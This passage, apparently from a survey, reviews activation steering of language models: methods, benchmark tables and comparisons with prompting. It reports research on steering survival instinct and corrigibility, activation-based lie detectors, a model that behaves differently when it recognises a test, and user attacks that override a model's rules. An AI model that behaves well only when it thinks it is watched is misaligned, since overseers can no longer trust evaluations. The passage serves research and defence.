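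| Main computation | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes per token | Up to 500 forward and backward passes per sentence | Two forward passes, once |

The last column leaves out the search for good settings, which ActAdd still needs even though it doesn't optimize the vector. Turner and colleagues usually tried coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and they found suitable prompt pairs by trial and error. They report that the settings are fairly stable from one use to the next, so the search need not start over each time.

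### Weddings, toxicity and film reviews

The main topic test used a vector for "weddings" minus a blank prompt. GPT-2 XL wrote 200 40-token continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". When the researchers added the vector at layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it. The effect is large, but the standard was lenient, since a single word such as "married" or "bride" was enough to count.

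They also measured how well the steered model predicted existing web text. Its perplexity fell to 0.875 times the original value on wedding-related sentences and to 0.994 times on other sentences. Adding the vector had very little effect on answers to general knowledge questions. The vector therefore did little harm where weddings were irrelevant, at least at this strength. At a coefficient of 100, however, another wedding vector produced incoherent text such as "I don't know what i n the being of it".

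To reduce toxicity, the researchers added the vector for "Love" minus "Hate" to OPT, a 2022 language model from Meta, and tested it on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity score fell by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112. Turner and colleagues describe ActAdd's results on toxicity and sentiment as state of the art. However, the toxicity comparison doesn't support a clear ranking, because two of the rival methods, FUDGE and Air-Decoding, ran on GPT-2 models, and a difference in score could come from the base model.

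The sampling also differed. ActAdd sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 30% of the probability, with a penalty on repetition, while the figures taken from other researchers came from sampling the full vocabulary without a penalty. Narrow sampling had already complicated the 2020 comparison of PPLM with GPT-2.

The same vector, reversed where necessary, was also used to change the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the continuations' perplexity and the share that a classifier labeled as having the requested sentiment.

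| Method | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT alone | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT with ActAdd | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA 3 alone | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA 3 with ActAdd | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |

ActAdd moved the sentiment in both directions but made the text noticeably less fluent. FUDGE, from 2021, was better at making text negative and about as good as ActAdd on OPT at making it positive, with similar perplexity. ActAdd's advantage was that it needed only two words instead of a trained classifier.

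### Truthfulness in selected attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, independently developed a similar method for controlling truthfulness. In LLaMA-7B, a classifier using the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. They reasoned that if the activations already contained this information, shifting them might bring it out.

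Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. They paired each question with its sample answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step made up of many parallel units called heads. For every head, they trained a probe, a small linear classifier that estimates from the head's output whether an answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

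They then edited only the heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they averaged the outputs for true answers and for false answers, and took the direction θ from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, its output at that head changes by

head output ← head output + α · σ · θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. The control strength α therefore counts standard deviations. If σ is 0.2 and α is 10, the shift is 2 units, and a head whose outputs vary twice as much gets a shift twice as large.

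This is nearly equivalent to ActAdd, though it looks more intricate. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix Q before joining the running total of activations, so the edit adds α · σ · Qθ, which is the same vector for every token and every prompt. Summing these vectors over the selected heads gives one fixed vector per layer, determined by the labels and probes.

The method raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can be truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the main measure also counted how informative the answers were. Intervening too strongly made the model less helpful. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers, and human reviewers in a blind check found that these judges slightly overestimated truthfulness. Since the directions came from TruthfulQA, the result is mainly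 evidence that the method helps a model resist the kind of misconception that benchmark tests. The gains were smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions.

The probes also reveal a close connection to PPLM. If a probe estimates the probability of truth as p = sigmoid(θ·x), the gradient of log p with respect to the activation x is

∇ log p = (1 − p) θ.

PPLM reduces to adding a probe's weights as a steering vector when its classifier is linear and acts directly on the activations being edited. The gradient then always points along those weights, θ, and only its size depends on the text. PPLM's sentiment settings divide the gradient by its length, which would leave the same vector for every token. PPLM needs a new gradient each time only because its classifier sits later in the network than the activations it edits, so the gradient has to pass through layers whose behavior depends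 on the text. Li and colleagues also describe adding a probe's weights as equivalent to one gradient step.

### Averaging over hundreds of questions

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters, one matching the behavior and the other its opposite. For the behavior of accepting correction, one question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

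v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the same arithmetic that Shen, Mueller and colleagues applied to autoencoder codes in 2019. The pairing is an improvement because both sides contain identical questions, so any difference in subject cancels. The letters "A" and "B" also affect the activations, but their effects cancel if each letter is the matching answer equally often.

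The researchers added the vector at one layer and at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviors in chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. For some of these behaviors, the table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the matching answer on 50 new questions. Corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction.

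| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In the multiple-choice test, steering could increase or decrease most behaviors, but adding the sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy. In free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised GPT-4's average sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26 on a scale up to 10, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.26. At twice the strength, the model answered a proposal to eat only dessert with "I think that's a great idea!" Refusal changed clearly in the multiple-choice test, but its free-form rating hardly moved, from 4.60 with the vector subtracted to 4.62 with it added. Panickssery and colleagues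 conclude that steering worked for all seven behaviors, but these figures only partly support that conclusion.

They also conclude that the vectors barely affected the model's general ability. On a two-choice version of a broad knowledge test, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would give 0.50, so the drop to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing. That drop occurred when they subtracted the hallucination vector, as someone would to make the model more accurate.

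Another limitation of a fixed vector is that it pushes equally hard whether or not the model already shows the behavior. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes contrastive activation addition for this, because the same strength can then lead to different amounts of the behavior in different contexts. However, computing the vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor and needs no backward passes.

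### Using a direction to monitor a model

A steering vector that can change a trait can also measure it. The vector's dot product with the model's activations at each token gives that token a score. Panickssery and colleagues calculated a closely related score for a reply to a request for help with hacking. The words "I cannot help" scored high on refusal, and the words that described the hacking scored low.

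Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built their approach around this double use in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for honesty, they gave a chatbot true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and recorded its activations at each token. They then computed the differences between paired activations and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences varied most. No one had to label which answers were honest, though the instructions supplied the contrast. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), also divides the field into reading representations and controlling them.

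The direction correctly classified whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest in more than 90% of new examples. Zou and colleagues then built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers. In one story, a student who has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook must report his grade, and the detector reacted when the model claimed a B+ instead of a D−. It also reacted to honest passages that discussed lying, so it may respond to the subject of dishonesty as well as to dishonesty itself. A similar detector for immorality reacted to harmless uses of the words "use the gun". The paper presents the lie detector as a demonstration and does not fully evaluate it.

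A direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily control it. In tests on whether one situation is more pleasant than another, the direction found by logistic regression classified the situations most accurately, but adding it to the activations had little or no effect on the text. The difference between class averages worked well for both classification and steering. This is a reason to be cautious about monitoring, since a direction may track a concept without affecting what the model does.

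For control, the researchers compared several ways of making Llama 2 more truthful. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

| Method | 7B chat model | 13B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of ActAdd | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector, computed anew for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning towards steered activations | 42.3% | 47.5% |

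The contrast vector was the most effective. The model processes each question twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the vector for that question. Classifier-free guidance also compares two prompts, but it uses logits instead of activations. Computing a new vector for each input took more than three times the usual computation, which lost much of the speed that had made fixed vectors attractive.

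The last row shows how Zou and colleagues avoided that cost. They attached small trainable matrices to the model and trained them to reproduce the steered activations:

loss = ‖R_new(x) − (R(x) + αv)‖

R(x) stands for the original model's activations on a text x, R_new(x) for those of the model with the matrices, and v for the contrast vector. After training, the model produces shifted activations without an instruction or an added vector. The same method also reduced immoral behavior in text-based adventure games. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the score for immoral actions fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while the game reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4.

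They also tried a rule that adds the vector if the activations already lean towards a concept and subtracts it if they lean away, which strengthens both tendencies. When the vector represents the harmfulness of a request, the rule separates harmful requests more clearly from harmless ones in the model's activations. Under an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to each request, the rule raised a chatbot's refusal rate for harmful instructions from 16% to 83%. The share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%. In 2019, PPLM had reduced the effect of a similar kind of optimized string, which was designed to produce racist text.

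### Learned features and personas

All of these methods require someone to think of the contrast first. Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative, because they find features without any labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one means. Every feature has a fixed direction d and, for each token, a strength f. Setting the strength to a chosen value s adds

(s − f) · d

to the activations. This is once again an added vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is, so a feature that has reached the chosen value gets no further push.

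The best-known demonstration is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They found a feature in the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The experiment showed that a single feature can strongly affect a commercial model's behavior, although a model altered in this way has little practical use.

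In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues returned to using differences between average activations and automated the writing of contrasting prompts. A user supplies the name and a short description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that might reveal it. The persona vector is the average activation in answers that show the trait minus the average in answers that do not.

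The most distinctive result was a way to limit the harm from fine-tuning on flawed data, which can make a model more sycophantic or malicious. The researchers added the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already shifts the model toward the trait, training builds less of that shift into the weights. The trait increased less than it did without the vector, and the model kept more of its general ability than when the researchers subtracted the vector after training.

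Steering can also help to test a model before its release. Panickssery and colleagues suggested adding vectors to provoke unwanted behavior that ordinary prompts rarely bring out. Anthropic used steering in a related way when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's system card (2025), a report on its abilities and risks. The model often recognized that it was being tested, which raised the question of whether it behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognizing a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. They used the steered model to check whether the test results could be trusted, and users never received it.

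### Old parts and new ones

Activation steering methods after 2022 took four parts from earlier work on controllable generation. PPLM had steered a frozen model through its activations. The 2022 paper had added a vector at one layer. It had also taken the difference between two class averages, as autoencoder researchers had done before it. Every method since at least *Hafez*, the 2017 poetry generator, had a number that set the strength of control, and setting it too high had always damaged the text.

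Computing the steering vector from ordinary forward passes was new for pretrained language models and made steering quick enough for casual experiments. Researchers also moved from steering topics and film reviews to steering honesty, sycophancy and refusal, partly because the models had changed. Llama 2's chat versions had tendencies to refuse requests and defer to users that researchers could steer, while GPT-2 had no such tendencies.

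Monitoring departed less from earlier work. PPLM's sentiment classifier already read an attribute from a language model's activations, but Dathathri and colleagues used it only to calculate edits. Zou and colleagues used such readings on their own, as warnings about what a model might be doing. The earlier work offers the weakest precedent for using a vector during training, either as a target for the activations or as protection against bad data. Hu and colleagues had trained a generator with an attribute model in 2017, but they aimed to build the attribute into the generator and had no existing direction to add or subtract.

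### Continuation or rediscovery

The papers' text and reference lists give mixed evidence on whether safety researchers knew of the earlier techniques or reinvented them.

| Paper | Cites PPLM | Cites the 2022 steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Panickssery and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | No | No |

Turner and colleagues call PPLM "an early antecedent", credit the 2022 paper with helping to pioneer the field, and use its term "steering vector". One version of their paper lists PPLM both among methods that change a model's weights and, correctly, among those that change activations. Li and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations back to plug-and-play generation. They include GeDi in that earlier work, although GeDi reweights output probabilities and needs no backward pass.

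Citing a method doesn't show that researchers started from it. Turner's group first added and subtracted activations in a network trained to move through a maze, then tried the same thing on GPT-2 XL. Zou and colleagues cite ActAdd but take their framework from cognitive neuroscience, and their examples of structure in neural networks come from word vectors and image models. Several groups seem to have arrived at the same arithmetic by different routes, probably because it had long been familiar from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen".

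Turner's group claimed only to be the first to steer language models by adding vectors found without optimization. The 2019 work of Shen, Mueller and colleagues is nearly a counterexample, since they computed their sentiment offset by encoding sentences and averaging. However, they had trained the whole autoencoder so that such arithmetic would work, and the offset changed the code of an existing sentence.

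A 2017 OpenAI experiment is a closer precedent in another respect. Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked sentiment in a language model trained on product reviews, and by fixing its value they could make the model write positive or negative reviews. But they located the unit by fitting a classifier to labeled reviews, and they overwrote one number instead of adding a vector. The claim of priority therefore holds only narrowly, for adding vectors to a frozen, general-purpose language model. Li and colleagues computed their directions by averaging at about the same time, and used optimization only to choose the attention heads.

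## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Control codes, classifiers and second language models compensated for GPT-2's inability to follow a plain request. Instruction training removed most of the need for them, because an instruction works like a control code that users can write in their own words. InstructCTG (2023), as Ashok and Póczos describe it in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024), expressed constraints on the text as natural-language instructions and fine-tuned a model to follow them.

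The older methods also took more preparation because they usually needed labeled text for each attribute. Ashok and Póczos note that virtually all work on toxicity relied on one dataset of labeled comments. For attributes without such a dataset, they gave a language model a written description and had it label sample texts. But a model that can recognize an attribute from a description can often write text with that attribute on request, and in those cases a classifier trained on its labels adds little.

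### Older methods against a plain request

To see how much the older methods still contributed, Ashok and Póczos compared FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding (a variant of DExperts) and NeuroLogic with prompting on Mistral 7B and its instruction-trained version. The prompt was a single unrefined sentence, such as "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment". NeuroLogic resembles FUDGE, but it generates a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores that instead of predicting the outcome with a classifier.

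Each method continued 50 openings per task, or 20 for topic control. Three paid raters scored every text from 1 to 10. The human row in the table shows scores for texts the first author wrote. For toxicity and sentiment, the no-control and DExperts rows come from the base model. All other model results come from the instruction-trained model.

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
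|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| Plain request | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Human | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

The plain request came first among the automatic methods in every column, though only narrowly for sensational text, and roughly matched the human writer. The older methods still usually improved on the uncontrolled model, and FUDGE did about as well on the base model as on the instruction-trained one. On a further task, writing ironic stories, there are no reported results for FUDGE and NeuroLogic because they ran too slowly. The plain request scored 7.65 for irony, below the human writer's 7.91.

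Prompting had more trouble with counting. When continuing openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the model kept to between one and ten words 78% of the time, but wrote exactly five words only 12% of the time and exactly ten only 14%. No method produced a text with exactly one noun or exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic beat the plain request when the text had to contain exactly two sentences (100% against 92%) but did worse when it had to contain exactly one (50% against 88%). Outside scoring is most likely to help with requirements like these and Shakespeare's couplets, which a program can check precisely. These results come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well present-day models count.

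### How AxBench ranks the methods

*AxBench* (2025) extended the comparison to activation steering. It uses 500 concepts for each setting, such as "terms related to apple trees", taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a method can learn from 72 responses that contain it and 72 that don't. The steered model then has to respond to an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its response.

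GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The total is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while one that repeatedly mentions apple trees but ignores the question gets 0. This makes the test much stricter than the word count used for ActAdd's wedding vector.

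The table gives scores for interventions at layer 20. The scores come from *AxBench* and two later papers that reproduce its results, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026).

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, trained edits to activations in several layers | 0.722 | 0.777 |
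| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through small added matrices | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A method would score 0.178 if 9% of its answers were perfect and the rest failed completely. The simple averaging used in many 2023 safety methods therefore did far worse than prompting, and the autoencoder features came last even though the concepts were descriptions of such features. Training the vector narrowed the gap with prompting. GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts, which helped the prompting result somewhat.

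### What later methods changed

Wu and colleagues improved the training with RePS, which uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the vector w is present, training favors the answer with the concept. It favors the other answer after removing w's direction from the activations h:

h ← h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) · w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (2, 0), removing the part of h that lies along w leaves (0, 1). One vector trained this way scored 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model. LoReFT with the same training scored 0.805 on the 2B model, better than prompting. But on the newer 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547, compared with 1.230 and 1.269 for the vector. Larger models follow instructions better, so tests on small models probably make steering look more competitive than it is.

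Heyman and Vandeputte took prompting itself as their model for steering. They compared the activations for the same answer with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods push equally hard at every token. Their replacement for the prompt therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

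h ← h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the control strength, and w and b are trained to detect where to apply steering. When applied at every layer, this method scored 0.871 and 1.120 on AxBench, higher than prompting on both models. It scored higher because the answers included the concept more often, but the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

On Gemma 2 9B, prompting still had a large lead for instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. The model followed 85.7% of them with prompting, compared with 71.9% with the best version of the new method. The two methods were close on the other three models. Unlike a written instruction, a vector for "write several sections" can't specify the number. Combining the two methods worked better than prompting alone, but made the output of certain models less coherent.

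AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, which also covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to attacks. On both Gemma 2 models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall, including Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method. Trained vectors generally offered a better balance between strength and damage than simple averages.

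Fine-tuning scores have also risen. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on Gemma 2 2B, up from 0.641 in the original benchmark, and another kind of trained adapter scored 0.867. Such a large change for one method suggests that the rankings depend partly on how carefully researchers tune each method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that sparse autoencoders had scored low partly because many features had the wrong descriptions. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. Prompting also benefited from the simpler descriptions and remained ahead.

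### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average scores don't show how steering affects individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that matches the intended behavior and subtracted the logit of the opposite answer. They did this at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. If the difference rises steadily from 1 to 4 over that range, the slope is 1 and steering works. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended behavior.

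In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B in the training data, but the models were still easier to steer when the matching answer had a particular letter, which differed between datasets. Vectors usually still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's message, though less well on average.

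Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 of these datasets. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for matching and opposite answers were well separated along the vector. Developers can measure both before they use a vector. Braun also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors with clearly different directions but similar effects. So a vector that works may not be the only direction for a behavior, or the one the model uses.

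A developer who releases a steered model also can't adjust the strength for every user. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu et al., 2026) tested each method at one fixed strength while varying the prompts. When used to reduce hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the correct option from 0.59 to 0.78, but with a role-playing instruction added, the probability was 0.67. The instruction may also have lowered the unsteered model's score, so the drop may not be entirely due to weaker steering. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same method raised the probability only from 0.46 to 0.52 even without the role-playing instruction. These tests covered four simple methods on older models, and the trained vectors of 2025 and 2026 may be more reliable when prompts change.

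### Control and quality in summaries

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how steering affects the text a model writes. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models as they summarized chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They made each steering vector by averaging activation differences over 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and measured topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

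The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries by Llama 3 1B, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Written instruction | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Vector at strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vector at strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

The vector could have a stronger effect than the instruction, but strengths above 2 seriously damaged the summaries. They first included invented facts that suited the requested tone, then broke down into repeated words. The invented facts are more worrying than the repetition because a summary that contains them can still be fluent. Prompting barely affected quality and, in larger models, controlled the attributes about as well as steering did, which fits the results for Gemma 3.

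The best compromise was to use prompting and steering together at moderate strength. With Gemma 3 12B, a written instruction combined with a vector at strength 0.5 moved the average sentiment by about 0.5, while the vector alone needed three times the strength for a similar shift.

### Which old weaknesses returned

The loss of fluency at high steering strength has clearly returned. The repeated words in these summaries are much the same failure as PPLM's repetition of "experiment", and Yang and colleagues found across many methods that stronger control generally brought more side effects. Newer methods have changed the strength at which text deteriorates, and larger models can be steered more strongly before it does.

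Some attributes also remain harder to control than others. In the summaries, vectors changed topic, sentiment and readability, but toxicity appeared only at strengths that ruined the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. The paper's method scored 1.399 for "evaluate" and 0.764 for "create" on AxBench's scale. Every method scored below 0.51 for "remember", which required the model to elaborate less than it usually does.

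Evidence is mixed on whether steering one attribute affects others. Braun and colleagues found that steering for toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering for sentiment didn't make them more toxic, and most other pairs of attributes hardly affected one another. Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities and found more damage. When they used prompts in other languages, steering often kept its intended effect but made answers less relevant and less fluent, which a test for the concept alone would not detect.

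A general language model now scores outputs in place of sentiment and toxicity classifiers. It can judge any concept from a description, but it makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that matched the requested topic but received zero for it, which makes the whole score zero under AxBench's formula. In a small trial, students tended to be more generous than the judge on some scores, though there was no clear sign that the judge favored one steering method over another. Ashok and Póczos also found an advantage for prompting with human raters, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from model judges, but small differences between methods on AxBench deserve less trust.

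### Reasons to steer anyway

A steering vector doesn't depend on the model following a written instruction, which matters when two instructions conflict. Wu and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models a rule to suppress a certain behavior, such as including a telephone number, and had users tell the model to ignore the rule. They compared putting the rule in the system prompt with subtracting a vector from the activations. Scores again run from 0 to 2.

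| Test and model | Written rule | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concepts, 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| Ordinary concepts, 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 |
| User attacks the rule, 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| User attacks the rule, 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The attack tests used a separate set of 20 rules, so only the comparison within each row is fair. Prompting was better in ordinary use and much worse under attack. The written rule also failed more often in the larger model, presumably because that model was also better at following the attacker's instructions. The role-playing results from Ding and colleagues show that the protection has limits. Steering can also work against safety. In the summarization study, Llama 3 3B wrote toxic text at moderate strengths only when a vector and a written instruction both pushed it toward toxicity.

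Steering strength can also be adjusted continuously. A user can prompt for a "slightly" more positive summary but can't directly choose an amount between "slightly" and "very". In Braun and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, average sentiment rose steadily with the strength of the vector. Yang and colleagues count this adjustability as the main remaining advantage of activation steering, because it can reach levels of expression that their prompts did not. However, Ding and colleagues found that some methods respond erratically as the strength changes, and for the questions with negative slopes in Tan and colleagues' study, increasing the strength moves the model further from the intended behavior.

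Steering's most distinctive use for researchers is testing what a representation does. A feature that is active in posts about baseball might respond to baseball, to sports in general or to some quirk of the forum. If increasing its activation makes the model write about baseball in answer to unrelated questions, that supports the first explanation in a way that reading the activations alone could not. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage". The damage makes steering less useful in a product but doesn't invalidate the experiment. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the steering strength or the layer may have been wrong.

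Heyman and Vandeputte used the same approach to study prompting. In Llama 3.2 3B, they compared their all-layer method with an instruction to be sycophantic. From the tenth layer on, the method produced activations closer to those under the original instruction than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. Moving activations along one direction per layer, by an amount that varies from token to token, can therefore reproduce the instruction's effect quite closely. For several of the format instructions, training barely improved the match, so one direction per layer probably could not capture their effect.
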